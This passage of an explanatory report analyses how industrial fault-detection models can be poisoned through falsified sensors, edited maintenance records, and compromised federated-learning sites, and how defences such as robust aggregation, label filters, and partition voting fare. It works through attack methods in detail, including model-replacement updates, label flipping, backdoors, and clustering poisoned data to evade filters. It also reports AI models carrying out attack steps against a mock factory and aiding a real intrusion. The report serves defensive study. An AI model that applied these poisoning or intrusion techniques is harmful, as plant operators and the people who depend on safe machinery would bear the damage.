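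Plants often install several sensors where a wrong reading would be dangerous. With three level sensors on a tank, the controller can use the middle value. If one sensor fails or an attacker controls it, the middle value still stays within the range of the other two readings. An attacker who controls two of the three can set the middle value to anything.

The three-sensor arrangement relies on two sensors rarely being wrong at once. If each sensor has a 1 percent chance of being wrong on a given day, independently of the others, at least two will be wrong on about one day in 3,400. These odds don't apply if the sensors share a gateway or a password, because one intrusion then reaches all of them. Using three sensors may even make matters worse in that case, since three false readings that agree are more convincing than one.

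In a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen, AI models attacked a mock factory that had shared access of this sort. One model found a single gateway with live, logged-in sessions to fourteen devices, including every programmable controller it had identified, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*.

Sensors give more protection if they measure different things and send their data over separate routes. A false vibration reading then also has to be consistent with the motor's current and the bearing's temperature. However, related signals alone did not stop two of the 2021 attacks on SWaT data.

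### Changing the label and leaving the machine alone

An intruder who alters business records can change labels without access to a sensor. The clearest demonstration that production records are vulnerable to this is Maggi and Pogliani's *Attacks on Smart Manufacturing Systems*, published by the security company Trend Micro around 2020, though it did not involve machine learning. *Attacks on Smart Manufacturing Systems* examined a research factory at Politecnico di Milano that makes toy mobile phones with ordinary industrial equipment. The factory's seven stations are coordinated by a manufacturing execution system, the software that turns orders into instructions for each machine. This system reads its work plans from a database and could not check whether a record was genuine.

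They assumed an attacker who could write one field in that database but not reach the factory network. By changing one value, they turned an order to drill on the right into one to drill on the left, and the drill made the hole on the wrong side. They also found that a value outside the expected range would stop production. They suggested, but did not demonstrate, that the attack would work even better if the attacker could make the camera check return "OK" for defective parts.

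Falsifying the check would be label flipping for a model that learns visual inspection from such records. The photograph would show a phone with its hole on the wrong side, but the stored result would be "OK". This could mislabel a whole batch with far less effort than changing the labels one at a time.

An altered screen might also lead an honest employee to enter a false label. The operator screens in the study's laboratory could display customized web pages, and the researchers altered one to show an error when the machine had finished the part correctly. They did not examine whether operators would believe the error. If an operator believed it and logged the part as defective, the record would have a real employee's name on it and show no sign of an intrusion.

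Small custom-built computers can falsify readings at the source. Almost half of the 20 practitioners Maggi and Pogliani surveyed said their factories used such devices, and only a minority of those had a process for assessing the risk. The survey is too small to show how common these devices are, and some respondents were recruited through online forums. In the Milan laboratory, a separate network of Raspberry Pi boards, which are cheap single-board computers, measured conditions such as temperature, pressure and noise. The software on these boards often includes third-party libraries that developers cannot easily verify. One tampered library could in principle falsify readings from every board that uses it.

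### How intruders get in

Maggi and Pogliani thought remote entry was "relatively unlikely" at the time because manufacturers usually kept such systems on isolated networks, but they expected this isolation to weaken. Surveys by the SANS Institute, a US cybersecurity training organization, suggest that outside connections are now a common way in.

Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* reports that 44 percent of respondents to a 2026 survey on AI threats to industrial systems named internet-reachable devices as an initial attack vector, up from 33 percent in 2025. The share naming supply-chain compromise rose from 21 to 30 percent, and the share naming removable media rose from 15 to 24 percent. Removable media had the largest proportional increase, 60 percent, although internet-reachable devices gained the most percentage points.

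These are shares of respondents, not of attacks. Help Net Security gives no sample size, so it's hard to know how much of the change is due to chance. There is also a commercial interest involving OPSWAT, a security vendor. The page for the SANS Institute webcast *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026) thanks a sponsor and lists the report's author and OPSWAT's director of product marketing as speakers. OPSWAT's product chief also commented on the results, recommending that data pipelines and portable devices be secured.

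Removable media still matter because the plants with the most isolated networks depend on them most. The survey's category includes USB drives, engineering laptops and media from vendors. An engineer who exports a month of historian data to train a model elsewhere may put readings and labels on the same drive, where the historian's access controls do not protect them.

Cloud connections can carry false data in both directions. In the same survey, 37 percent of organizations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimization or process control. Among the operational deployments, 26 percent could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection, and respondents were unsure about another 26 percent. An intruder in such a pipeline could change a target temperature directly. The plant would then run at the wrong temperature, the sensors would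 report that temperature accurately, and the next model might learn it as normal.

Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports on a separate SANS survey of 696 practitioners, 34 percent of whom had an incident in the past 12 months. Defenders caught only 41 percent of incidents within 24 hours, so a plant that retrains every night could train on an intruder's data before anyone noticed the intrusion.

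Compromised logins shared between office and plant systems were one of the two most common types of incident, at 31 percent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*. These logins can make false labels hard to trace. If an intruder uses a technician's account to change "bearing fault" to "healthy", the maintenance system logs the change under the technician's name. Suppliers may be no easier to monitor, since only a fifth of respondents had a fully functional programme for managing third-party risks.

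### What is on record

The reported incidents show that intruders have reached industrial data, but not that they have used it to poison a working model. The security company Kaspersky reviewed roughly forty attacks on industrial organizations from the second quarter of 2026. According to Help Net Security's summary of the review, most involved phishing, backdoors or ransomware, and a handful reached machinery. The summary doesn't mention any poisoned models.

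One discovery in the review, the sabotage software fast16, is fairly close to data poisoning. Its core components date from 2005, and it corrupts the results of engineering simulations without touching any machinery. One of its mechanisms acts only when the simulated material is denser than 30 g/cm³, as uranium is when compressed in a nuclear weapon. fast16 altered calculations rather than training data, but it is a real precedent for selectively corrupting technical data without warning the engineers who used it.

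The review also covers a group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran. Since at least March 2026, the group has been connecting to exposed PLCs in water systems, energy and government facilities. The FBI found that the intruders had manipulated data on operators' displays. These false numbers would poison a model only if they entered the historian and then a training set, and the account contains no indication that this happened.

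In Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), the head of the security company BlastWave says that attackers are already poisoning the models meant to automate industrial networks. He names no case, and his company sells protection against such attacks. The survey in the same release, which both companies sponsored, is more informative. Just over a third of respondents had controls against the manipulation of AI tools, and only 7.6 percent were very confident in them because they had tested them.

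The laboratory evidence is much stronger, but each project covers only part of an attack. The SWaT experiments measured how false data affected a detector after researchers had put the data into the training set or simulated its arrival. In the Milan study, researchers altered production records but did not train a model on them. Neither project traced an intrusion through to a retrained model that missed a real fault in a working plant.

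The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that there have been none. To confirm one, investigators would need the old training data, the model trained on it and some sign that someone changed the data on purpose. A plant that overwrites its training set at every retraining no longer has the old data. Without it, investigators cannot tell whether a model missed a bearing fault because of an attack or for some other reason.

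### Would an intruder bother?

An intruder with access to a plant often has quicker ways to do harm than poisoning data and waiting for a model to retrain. In one attack in Kaspersky's review, somebody switched refrigeration valves at an Israeli food producer to manual and fixed them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Help Net Security mentions attacks that disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states within six months, and one that stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Physical damage is still rare, though. The security vendor Waterfall counted 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*.

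Poisoning could suit a patient intruder because it may take effect weeks after the intruder has left, when the access logs may already be gone. A missed fault can look like bad luck or a poor model. Poisoning can also target the alarm itself, so that a later attack or ordinary wear goes unreported. fast16 is evidence that at least one highly skilled group preferred errors that nobody would notice. TechTarget cites a report by the security company Dragos that intruders now map control loops and steal alarm data. That information would help them plan around an alarm, but it would be just as useful for planning direct sabotage.

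An intruder can also hide a single attack without poisoning. In the Booz Allen tests, a model identified the possibility of sending commands to the controllers while falsifying the operators' screens. Falsifying the screens works immediately but, unlike poisoning, only while the intruder is present.

The objection is strongest for an intruder who can already command a PLC, but several of the entry points in the table don't allow that. A contractor with a login to the maintenance system cannot open a valve but may be able to edit repair entries, and the false labels this creates could be the contractor's only way to affect the machinery.

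False labels are an unreliable way to damage a plant, because a wrong label doesn't break anything by itself. Suppose a particular fault has a 10 percent chance of occurring in a year, the poisoned model misses it 80 percent of the time, and the plant's other alarms and inspections miss it half the time. The chance of the attack leading to damage that year is then 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 4 percent. The attacker also can't easily check whether the poisoning worked, since the same data can produce different models. An attacker who needs guaranteed damage on a specific day would choose another method, unless the poisoning is preparation for a second attack.

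Both kinds of attack are limited by how well the attacker understands the industrial process. According to Help Net Security's reading of the Kaspersky review, this understanding determines whether an attack is destructive or only a nuisance. The intruder at the food plant knew which valve positions would ruin a compressor. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment plants, deleted itself because of a coding error, and the function meant to raise the chlorine level only added text to a file.

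The knowledge an attacker needs to poison the data depends on the entry point. The tests on the simulated chemical plant suggest that gradually falsifying a sensor's readings is at least as demanding as sabotage. Flipping labels is far easier, because the readings that belong to a bearing fault are already labeled in plain words. The attacker still has to find out which records feed the model and which fault is worth hiding.

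AI models can supply some of this knowledge. In the October 2026 tests, Booz Allen's models achieved all eight attack objectives on an isolated testbed with hundreds of devices. The testers gave them the network's boundaries but no engineering documents. In one run, the models got from the outer perimeter to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but a single run replaced days of work by several specialists. People had to approve each step before anything physical happened.

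Booz Allen sells AI-based cyber defence, so it has an interest in the result. The published account describes no attempt to poison a model. In a real intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an AI model identified the utility's industrial gateway as a valuable target but failed to guess the passwords, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder got any further.

A model that can identify an industrial gateway might also identify the database table where a plant keeps its fault labels, which would remove one obstacle to label flipping. But the model's help also makes direct sabotage easier, so it gives an intruder no clear reason to prefer poisoning.

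## What can one compromised site do to a model trained by many?

One plant may have only two cracked shafts on record, while eleven plants together have twenty. Federated learning lets the plants train one shared model without showing each other their data. Each plant trains on its own readings and labels and sends only the resulting changes in the model's settings to a coordinator, such as the pump's manufacturer. If one plant's labels are false, the shared model can carry the error to plants that no intruder has entered.

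The harm depends mainly on what the intruder controls at the compromised plant. An intruder who controls the training software can send the coordinator any numbers. In one test with simple averaging, a single such site among ten ruined the shared model. An intruder who can only change labels does much less damage overall, but may still be able to hide a fault that few other plants have seen.

### One round of training

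Suppose that eleven factories run the same type of pump. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The coordinator sends the current model to all the factories, or to a random selection of them.
2. Each factory trains the model briefly on its own labelled readings.
3. Each factory sends back an update, which lists how much every setting changed.
4. The coordinator averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model and sends out the new version.

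The usual method, federated averaging or FedAvg, gives more weight to factories with more data:

Δ = Σ (nᵢ/n) Δᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the update from factory i, nᵢ is its number of training examples and n is the total. The coordinator normally has to rely on the nᵢ that each factory reports. If ten factories have 1,000 examples each and an eleventh, compromised factory claims 90,000, the compromised factory gets 90 percent of the weight unless the coordinator sets a limit.

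After step 4, every factory has a model partly shaped by the false labels. In the next round, factories with correct examples of the affected fault will slightly correct the model, but a factory that has never had the fault has no examples to correct it with. Such a factory may have joined to learn about faults it hasn't seen.

### Why the coordinator cannot check the labels

Companies use federated learning because they don't want to share their records. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes airlines that treat engine readings as competitive intelligence. *Robust Federated-Learning-Based Classifier for Smart Grid Power Quality Disturbances* (Alsabaan, Elsayed and colleagues, 2025) reports that power-grid operators also worry their data could reveal weak points to an attacker.

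The coordinator receives a long list of numbers, none of which corresponds to a particular repair or reading, so it cannot check whether a technician found an undamaged bearing in March. Each factory can check its own labels before training, but the others have to trust that it did.

As with a compromised sensor, encrypting the connection doesn't solve this. Some systems also encrypt the updates so that the coordinator can add them up without reading them. This better protects the factories' privacy but makes it harder to compare the updates and find a suspicious one.

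### One extreme update

Consider a single setting of the pump model. Ten factories report a change of 0.1 and the compromised one reports −5. With equal weights, the average is

(10 × 0.1 − 5) / 11 ≈ −0.36

The setting moves in the wrong direction, more than three times as far as the honest factories would have moved it. The median, the middle of the eleven values when sorted, is still 0.1.

An attacker can calculate what update to send. To make the average update of N sites equal X, the compromised site sends N times X minus the sum of the honest updates. In the example, that is 11 × (−0.36), or about −4, minus 1 for the ten honest updates of 0.1, which gives about −5. Late in training the honest updates are close to zero, so sending N times X is enough. Researchers call this attack model replacement.

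Alsabaan and colleagues tested the effect of one malicious site on a model that sorts electrical signals into 17 classes, one for undisturbed power and the rest for disturbances. They divided the data equally among ten simulated sites and trained for 80 rounds. Without an attack, the shared model was 96 percent accurate. When one site relabelled disturbances as undisturbed power and scaled up its update, accuracy fell to 5.88 percent. That is about one in 17, which is consistent with the model giving every signal the same label.

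Operators would notice such a collapse, so the targeted attack is more worrying. The malicious site relabelled only one disturbance, a voltage dip combined with waveform distortion, which can overheat transformers. With one malicious site in ten, the model's accuracy on that disturbance fell from about 96 percent to nearly zero, while its accuracy on the other classes hardly changed. If all 17 classes were equally common, overall accuracy would have fallen by less than six percentage points.

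The coordinator can prevent the crudest version by limiting the size of each update. With a limit of 0.2 in either direction, the −5 counts as −0.2 and the average is about 0.07, lower than it should be but in the right direction.

### Wrong labels without an extreme update

A contractor who can edit repair records but not the training software cannot send an arbitrary update such as −5, because each wrong label has a limited effect on the update. In logistic regression, for example, each reading contributes the predicted probability minus the label to the gradient for the model's constant term, so flipping a label from 1 to 0 changes that contribution by 1. If a factory has 10,000 readings and somebody relabels 100 bearing faults as healthy, the average contribution changes by only 0.01. A limit on the size of updates would probably not catch such a small change.

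The effect on the shared model is also small if the other factories have many correctly labeled examples of the fault. When every factory takes one small training step per round, federated averaging gives the same result as training on all the data in one place. The attack is then ordinary label flipping, limited to one site's data. If eleven similar factories each have 100 examples of the bearing fault and the compromised one mislabels all of its examples, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones ten to one.

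But if only two factories have ever had the fault, half of its labels are wrong. If only the compromised factory has had it, all of them are wrong, and no way of combining the updates can recover the correct labels.

Alsabaan and colleagues also measured label flipping without scaled-up updates. Replacing all labels at four of the ten sites with random ones reduced the model's accuracy only from 96 to 90 percent. The attack did more harm when the malicious sites kept only signals unlike those the other sites probably had and falsely labelled them all as undisturbed. One such site reduced accuracy to 93.3 percent, two to 85.9, three to 82.1 and four to 42.7.

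*Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Learning for Robust Anomaly Detection in Distributed Security*, a 2026 study of distributed sensing systems, found similar harm from consistent errors. Malicious sites swapped the labels for normal and abnormal data, and the performance of plain averaging deteriorated severely, particularly when 30 percent of the sites were malicious.

The effect also depends on the type of model. Bhatnagar, Chattanathan and colleagues (2024) compared seven types, including random forests and several neural networks, with 10 and with 100 sites in *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack*. They varied both the share of malicious sites and the share of labels each one flipped, from 10 to 100 percent. The types differed in how well they tolerated each. Both shares are needed to describe the size of a federated attack,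 because one site in ten that flips a tenth of its labels corrupts only 1 percent of all labels if the sites are the same size.

### An honest factory can look like an attacker

The obvious defence is to look for updates that differ from the rest. This works best when all the factories have similar data, as the simulated grid sites did. A real factory may have older pumps, a different liquid or a fault that nobody else has recorded, and its update will then differ from the others even if nobody has tampered with it.

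*Federated Learning for Defect Detection in Additive Manufacturing* (Ahmmed, Isanaka and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in metal 3D printing. The researchers divided sensor data from one laboratory machine among five simulated factories. The model had to decide whether the process was normal, had no powder or had no laser. At one factory, the researchers changed 90 percent of the "Normal" labels to "No Powder". They then compared the directions of the five factories' model updates and excluded any that didn't fit the main group.

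The filter excluded the poisoned factory and an honest one. The honest factory's own model was right only 50 percent of the time, compared with 96 to 100 percent at the three factories that remained, so its data was probably unusual or difficult. In a real network, the owner of that factory would get a shared model that had learned nothing from the factory's machines.

The study reports that the shared model's accuracy was 35 percent with all five factories and 98 percent after the filter removed two of them, but the one poisoned factory may not have caused the whole 63-point difference. The researchers give no result for five honest factories, and averaging such different models might have worked badly even without an attack. The three remaining factories also had excellent models before they joined.

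The 98 percent figure is also doubtful because the study reports a weighted F1 score of 0.80 for the filtered model. A model that is right 98 percent of the time would have a weighted F1 score of at least 0.96 on the same data, so either the two figures come from different test data or one of them is wrong.

### Rules that resist bad updates

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule whose result a few bad updates cannot move far. The table shows how many bad sites out of eleven each of the main rules can withstand. The median and the trimmed mean count as withstanding them if the result for each setting stays within the range of the honest values, and Krum does if its mathematical guarantee still applies.

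| Rule | What the coordinator does | Bad sites withstood, of eleven | Main problem when factories differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Adds up all the updates and divides | None | One large update can outweigh the rest |
| Median | Takes the middle value for each setting | Up to 5 | Loses what only a minority has learned |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the k highest and k lowest values, then averages | Up to k, at most 5 | May drop honest values from unusual factories |
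| Krum | Keeps the one update closest to its nearest neighbours | Up to 4 | Discards all the other factories' updates |
| Comparison with a trusted update | Trains on its own clean reference set and gives weight only to updates that point in a similar direction | No fixed number | Misjudges faults that its own data lacks |

Krum requires an estimate of the number of bad sites, f, in advance. With n sites, it scores each update by its distance from the n − f − 2 nearest others, and its guarantee holds only if n is greater than 2f + 2. In the example with −5, each of the four robust rules would give a change of 0.1 if the trimmed mean drops at least one value from each end and the trusted update is also 0.1.

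They do much less well with a rare fault. Suppose one setting helps the model recognize cracked shafts, which only three of the eleven factories have had. Two of them honestly report a change of 0.6. The third has flipped its labels and reports −0.6, while the other eight report 0. The average is about 0.05, a third of what it would be if all three were honest. The median is 0, so the model learns nothing about cracked shafts from this round.

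The median would also have been 0 if all three factories had been honest. Here the median does more harm than the attack, since even the poisoned average moved in the right direction. A trimmed mean that drops one value from each end gives about 0.07, but dropping two from each end gives 0. Krum would probably choose an update from one of the eight factories that had never seen the fault, although the many other settings in a real update would also affect its choice.

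A coordinator that compares each update with its own trusted update, rather than with those of other sites, does not need most sites to be honest. This method could support the two honest factories if the coordinator's clean reference set included cracked shafts. But somebody has to collect and check those examples, and if the coordinator already had good examples of every fault, the factories would have less reason to cooperate.

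Ahmmed and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which Krum, the trimmed mean and a trusted-update method called FLTrust all failed to distinguish hostile sites from honest ones when the sites' data differed. Mitra and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Farhadkhani and colleagues that robust learning becomes impossible if honest sites differ too much. Alsabaan and colleagues suggest grouping sites with similar data and looking for odd updates within each group. That should help, but each group has fewer sites, so one attacker among eleven factories could be one of three sites in its group.

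### Four airlines with different engine faults

Mitra and colleagues tested several of these rules on simulated aircraft-engine readings. Four operators trained a model to estimate how much longer an engine could run before failing and to identify its fault. Some operators' engines had only compressor wear, while others' also had fan wear. Because of these differences, averaging the four models was hardly any better than letting each operator train alone on its 50 engines, even when every operator was honest.

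The researchers got better results by sharing only the first part of the network, which turns sensor readings into features, and letting each operator train its own final layer. This closed about 70 percent of the gap between training alone and training on everyone's pooled data.

The most effective attack was a backdoor that made the model miss a failure when certain sensor values appeared. With plain averaging, it worked 94.9 percent of the time, and the model's accuracy on normal data did not measurably change. The study tested label flipping as a separate attack, so the 94.9 percent figure does not apply to it.

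Separate final layers gave no protection, because the backdoor was in the shared part of the network. Krum reduced the attack's success to roughly a tenth. Combining separate final layers with Krum on the shared part reduced it to 2.8 percent, but also slightly reduced accuracy.

When two of the four operators worked together, the median and the trimmed mean failed as completely as plain averaging, as expected, because both rules need an honest majority. Krum still worked, but its guarantee requires at least five sites for one attacker and seven for two. With four sites and f set to 1, Krum compares each update only with its nearest neighbour. If two attackers sent identical updates, each would be the other's nearest neighbour, so Krum should select their update. Its result against the attacks in the study is encouraging, but it isn't enough for a small group of companies to rely on.

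### Hiding one defect in industrial images

*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, preprint, March 2026) tested an attack designed to get past such filters. The test used pictures of steel surface defects, power-line faults and material textures, and simulated 20 sites, eight of them malicious. The coordinator chose ten sites for each of 200 rounds, and from round 50 onwards the malicious sites trained only on poisoned data.

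The attackers wanted the model to mistake one class for another, such as one type of steel defect for another type. PoiCGAN uses an image generator to produce pictures that resemble the first class but have the second class's label, instead of relabelling real pictures. This is meant to make the malicious sites' models look more like honest ones.

Without a defence, the model put 84 percent of test pictures from the targeted class into the attacker's chosen class, on average across the three data sets. Overall accuracy was 85 percent, about nine points lower than without an attack. The other three attacks in the study, including plain label flipping, had success rates 16 to 31 points lower and reduced accuracy by more than 20 points on average. (The abstract wrongly gives the 84 percent as PoiCGAN's lead over the other attacks.)

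The researchers then tried three defences, each on only one data set. One, FLAME, groups similar updates, limits their size and adds noise. Another, RLR, adjusts the learning rate in response to unusual updates.

| Data | Defence | Success of plain label flipping | Success of PoiCGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-line faults | FLAME | 8.7% | 56.5% |
| Steel surface defects | RLR | 25% | 70% |
| Material textures | Krum | 15% | 75% |

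The defences stopped most of the plain label flipping, but the malicious sites in this test trained only on poisoned data, which makes their updates easier to recognize. A site that flips a few labels among thousands of correct ones would be harder to detect, though it would also influence the model less.

PoiCGAN's results are a clear warning about filters that look for odd updates, but they don't show what one compromised site could do, because 40% of the sites were malicious. The attack became less effective when the researchers reduced that share. Krum was also tested beyond its guarantee, which covers at most three attackers among ten sites, not four. Some of the tests were also small. The percentages for power-line faults are consistent with a targeted class of 23 test pictures. If so, PoiCGAN succeeded on 13 and plain label flipping on two.

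### When poisoning stops

A compromised factory may send false updates during only part of the training. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) reports that, on standard image collections, a shared model could still become accurate if the poisoning stopped early. It concludes that malicious sites do the most damage when they take part often and in the later rounds.

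*Securing federated learning* (Khraisat, Alazab and colleagues, *Discover Internet of Things*, 2025) reports that even a small number of malicious participants can substantially reduce accuracy and recall, especially when the false labels concern particular classes. The tests used standard data sets, so they are only indirect evidence about factories.

Both studies propose much the same defence. The coordinator collects updates over several rounds and uses PCA to reduce each one to a few numbers, so that malicious sites stand out as a separate group. Using several rounds should make it easier to tell a persistent attacker from a site that sent one bad update by chance. But an honest factory with unusual pumps would also stand out in every round.

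Recovery is harder to rely on in a plant than in these experiments, because a self-learning model never finishes training and the factories use it throughout. If the coordinator removes a compromised factory in June, the others may correct the model by July, provided they have examples of the affected fault, but they all use the poisoned version until then.

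## Can wrong labels be removed or made harmless in training?

Software can correct many scattered label errors because they conflict with the surrounding data. It does much worse against a group of wrong labels that agree with each other, and it may erase evidence of a real fault that has occurred only once or twice. Other methods leave the wrong labels in place and train the model so that a limited number of them cannot change its answer. Some of these methods come with a mathematical proof, but on standard test data the proofs typically cover wrong labels on only about 1 percent of the examples. The studies behind them used pictures, text and networks of linked records instead of plant data.

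### Correcting labels by their neighbours

An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible tends to flip the labels of clear cases, which then stand out from the examples around them. Paudice and colleagues built a filter on this idea. It works as follows:

1. For each training example, find the k most similar examples.
2. Find the most common label among them.
3. If that label's share reaches a threshold η, set between 0.5 and 1, give it to the example. Otherwise leave the example alone.

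The software can repeat the whole process until no more labels change.

Suppose a plant uses ten neighbours and a threshold of 0.8 on its vibration data. Someone mistypes the label of a healthy reading of 2.0 mm/s as "faulty". The reading's ten nearest neighbours are all healthy, so the filter corrects the label.

Suppose the plant has also recorded two cracked shafts, with one reading each. The ten nearest neighbours of each reading are the other cracked shaft and nine healthy pumps. The healthy share is 0.9, so the filter relabels both cracked shafts as healthy. This is the same calculation that corrected the typing error, so it cannot separate a real but rare fault from a wrong label. At this threshold, a fault needs at least four similar examples to survive, because each then has three neighbours with the fault label and only seven healthy ones.

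In tests by Paudice and colleagues with 20 percent of the labels flipped, the filter brought the error on the cancer records and the spam back to about its level on clean data, and the error on the digits to slightly above that level. On clean data, the filter made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it relabelled some genuine examples. Larger neighbourhoods worked better when many labels were wrong, and smaller ones when few were. Raising the threshold made the filter less effective.

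Paudice and colleagues expected the filter's mistakes to do little harm, since it should relabel a similar share of genuine examples in both classes. That is plausible for their data, where the smaller class made up at least 37 percent of examples. In the vibration data, only 1.8 percent of readings are faulty, so nearly all the mistakes would relabel faulty readings as healthy.

The filter can add to an attacker's damage. In the decision-tree example, four changed labels left a leaf with 14 "faulty" and 16 "healthy" labels. If the ten neighbours of each reading in that leaf have the same mix, slightly more than half of them are labelled "healthy" on average. With the threshold of 0.5 that Paudice and colleagues used, the filter would probably relabel more true faults as healthy than it restored.

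### Repair entries that predict one another

The filter that del Moral and colleagues designed for the sterilizers' service log compares whole repairs instead of single readings. They reasoned that the same fault should cause similar symptoms each time. If a model trained on the readings before some replacements can predict another replacement, all of them probably had the same cause. If the others don't help predict a replacement, it is more likely to mislead the model.

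To score a group of replacements, the software leaves out each one in turn, trains a classifier on the rest, and tests it on the one left out. The group gains a point each time the classifier's AUROC (the ranking score used for visual inspection above) is over 0.9, and loses a third of a point each time it isn't. Even 34 replacements can form about 17 billion groups, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best groups found so far and recombines them.

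With so few examples, this search can pick up chance patterns such as a change in the weather or the water temperature. To counter this, the researchers ran the resulting model on the next half-year of data, collected its false alarms, and added the readings before each one as further "SAFE" examples. They then restarted the search, with a small bonus for every false alarm that the new classifier avoided.

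| Replacements used for training | Model | Predicted | Missed | False alarms | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year (34) | Basic filter | 24 | 70 | 76 | 0.25 |
| First half-year (34) | Refined filter | 30 | 64 | 67 | 0.31 |
| First year (98) | Basic filter | 7 | 40 | 53 | 0.13 |
| First year (98) | Refined filter | 12 | 35 | 47 | 0.23 |

(The F1 scores follow from the counts in the other columns.)

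The refinement helped in both tests, but the study does not show how much of the improvement came from the filtering, because it has no results for a model trained on the unfiltered log. The refined model also had the advantage of learning from an extra half-year of false alarms. Even so, it missed 68 percent of the replacements in one test and 74 percent in the other.

Those figures are hard to judge because the test labels come from the same unreliable log. Some missed replacements may have involved sound parts, and some false alarms may have been real faults.

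The search selected 17 of the 34 replacements from the first half-year, and the classifier could predict only seven of those well. The others may have been misleading entries, or genuine faults that happened only once or left no trace in the pressure and temperature readings. The method assumes only one type of fault. Del Moral and colleagues acknowledge that a sterilizer has many and leave this problem to later work.

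Comparing whole repairs does solve one problem that would defeat the neighbour filter. Each value in the sterilizer data is the difference between two averages over 100 cycles, so consecutive cycles share nearly all of their measurements. If a false log entry mislabels a run of cycles, the nearest neighbours of each will mostly be other cycles from the same run, with the same wrong label. The neighbour filter would keep these labels because they match.

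### Disagreement with a model

Software can also look for wrong labels by training a model and listing the examples whose labels the model assigns a low probability. Del Moral and colleagues classify their own filter as this kind of method, and cite a 2019 method by Nguyen and colleagues that uses a neural network's outputs during training.

The timing matters if the network is large. Wrong labels stand out by their high losses only until the network has memorized them.

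A safer way is to divide the data into ten parts and check the labels in each part with a model trained on the other nine. All the sensor data from one repair or one week has to stay in the same part, because a random split would put near-copies of each mislabelled reading, with the same wrong label, in the other nine. The check will also flag genuine rare faults, so an engineer has to look at the flagged readings before anyone deletes them.

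### A clean reference set

Defenders have to choose every filter's settings using data that the attacker cannot change. Paudice and colleagues used a clean reference set of 100 examples to choose the number of neighbours. They consider this realistic because staff can check a small amount of data before a system goes into use, whereas poisoned data typically arrives later, when the system retrains on data from outside.

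A reference set can also show which training examples do harm. Paudice and colleagues describe an earlier method that measures how each example affects the classifier's performance and discards those that make it worse. This works in some cases, and influence functions make it faster.

The most direct use of a reference set is to test each new model before it replaces the old one. The test's reliability depends on how many examples of each fault the set contains. Suppose poisoning makes a model miss half of all cracked shafts. If the set contains two cracked shafts, the model has a 25 percent chance of classifying both correctly and passing. Reducing this chance to below 5 percent requires five cracked shafts, or 29 if the model misses only one in ten.

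The faults in a reference set have to be separate, since 29 consecutive readings from one cracked shaft are little better than a single reading. A reference set is therefore a good test for common faults but a poor one for rare faults. It also cannot reveal a backdoor unless it contains the trigger. It becomes outdated as the process drifts, so a good new model may appear worse than the old one.

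### Wrong labels that support one another

The main objection to filters is that an attacker who knows how one works can prepare data that passes it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested this with an attacker who could add false examples equal to at most 3 percent of the training data. The defender then removed the most suspicious 5 percent of each class and trained a linear classifier on the rest. The researchers tried five filters and counted an attack as successful only if it substantially raised the classifier's error with every one of them.

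| An example is suspicious if | Does a tight group of false examples pass? |
|---|---|
| Its fifth-nearest neighbour is far away | Yes, because the group's members are close to one another |
| A model trained on all the data fits it badly | Often, because fitting the group lowers the total loss more than fitting a single example |
| It does not match the main patterns in the data | Often, because the group can become one of those patterns |
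| It is far from the average of its class | No, because a small group hardly moves the average |
| It is far from its class average along the line between the two averages | No, for the same reason |

With poisoned examples equal to 3 percent of the training data, about 124 emails or 750 reviews, the attacks raised the error on a set of spam emails from 3 to 24 percent and on film reviews from 12 to 29 percent. The older attacks tested all failed against these filters, so stopping a standard attack is weak evidence that a filter is strong.

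Filters based on class averages withstand grouping, but they did not stop attacks in which the researchers calculated false examples to do as much damage as possible while staying within the permitted distance from the average. These attacks take much more effort and knowledge than grouping. The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method.

Filters of this type can also remove correctly labelled readings of rare faults. They treat every class as having one centre, but a plant's "faulty" class may include 17 readings from worn bearings and one from a cracked shaft. The average then lies among the bearing readings, and the shaft reading is the furthest from it. Removing 5 percent of the 18 readings would remove about one, probably the one from the cracked shaft.

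Attackers lose very little by grouping their false examples together. Koh and colleagues consider a fixed filter whose permitted region has no gaps or dents. They prove that two distinct false examples, one in each class and repeated as often as necessary, can have any effect on an SVM or a logistic regression that a larger variety could. Deleting duplicates does not prevent this, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that such filters assume poisoned examples lie far from clean ones, and that they fail if the attacker puts poisoned examples near one another.

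The attackers in these tests could choose the measurements as well as the labels. Someone who can only edit a maintenance record must use the existing readings. However, industrial data already contains the groups, so even an honest mistake in the sterilizers' log can take the form that is hardest for filters to detect.

Adjusting the filter does not resolve this, because any setting that keeps small groups of genuine faults also keeps small groups of wrong labels. For example, with ten neighbours and a threshold of 0.8, the filter keeps a genuine fault if there are four similar examples of it. But if someone relabels four neighbouring bearing faults as healthy, each has three neighbours labelled "healthy" and seven labelled "faulty", so the filter keeps these wrong labels too.

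### Letting separate models vote

Partition voting leaves the wrong labels in the data but limits how many models each one can affect. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each part and let the models vote. Every example belongs to only one part, so a wrong label can change at most one vote.

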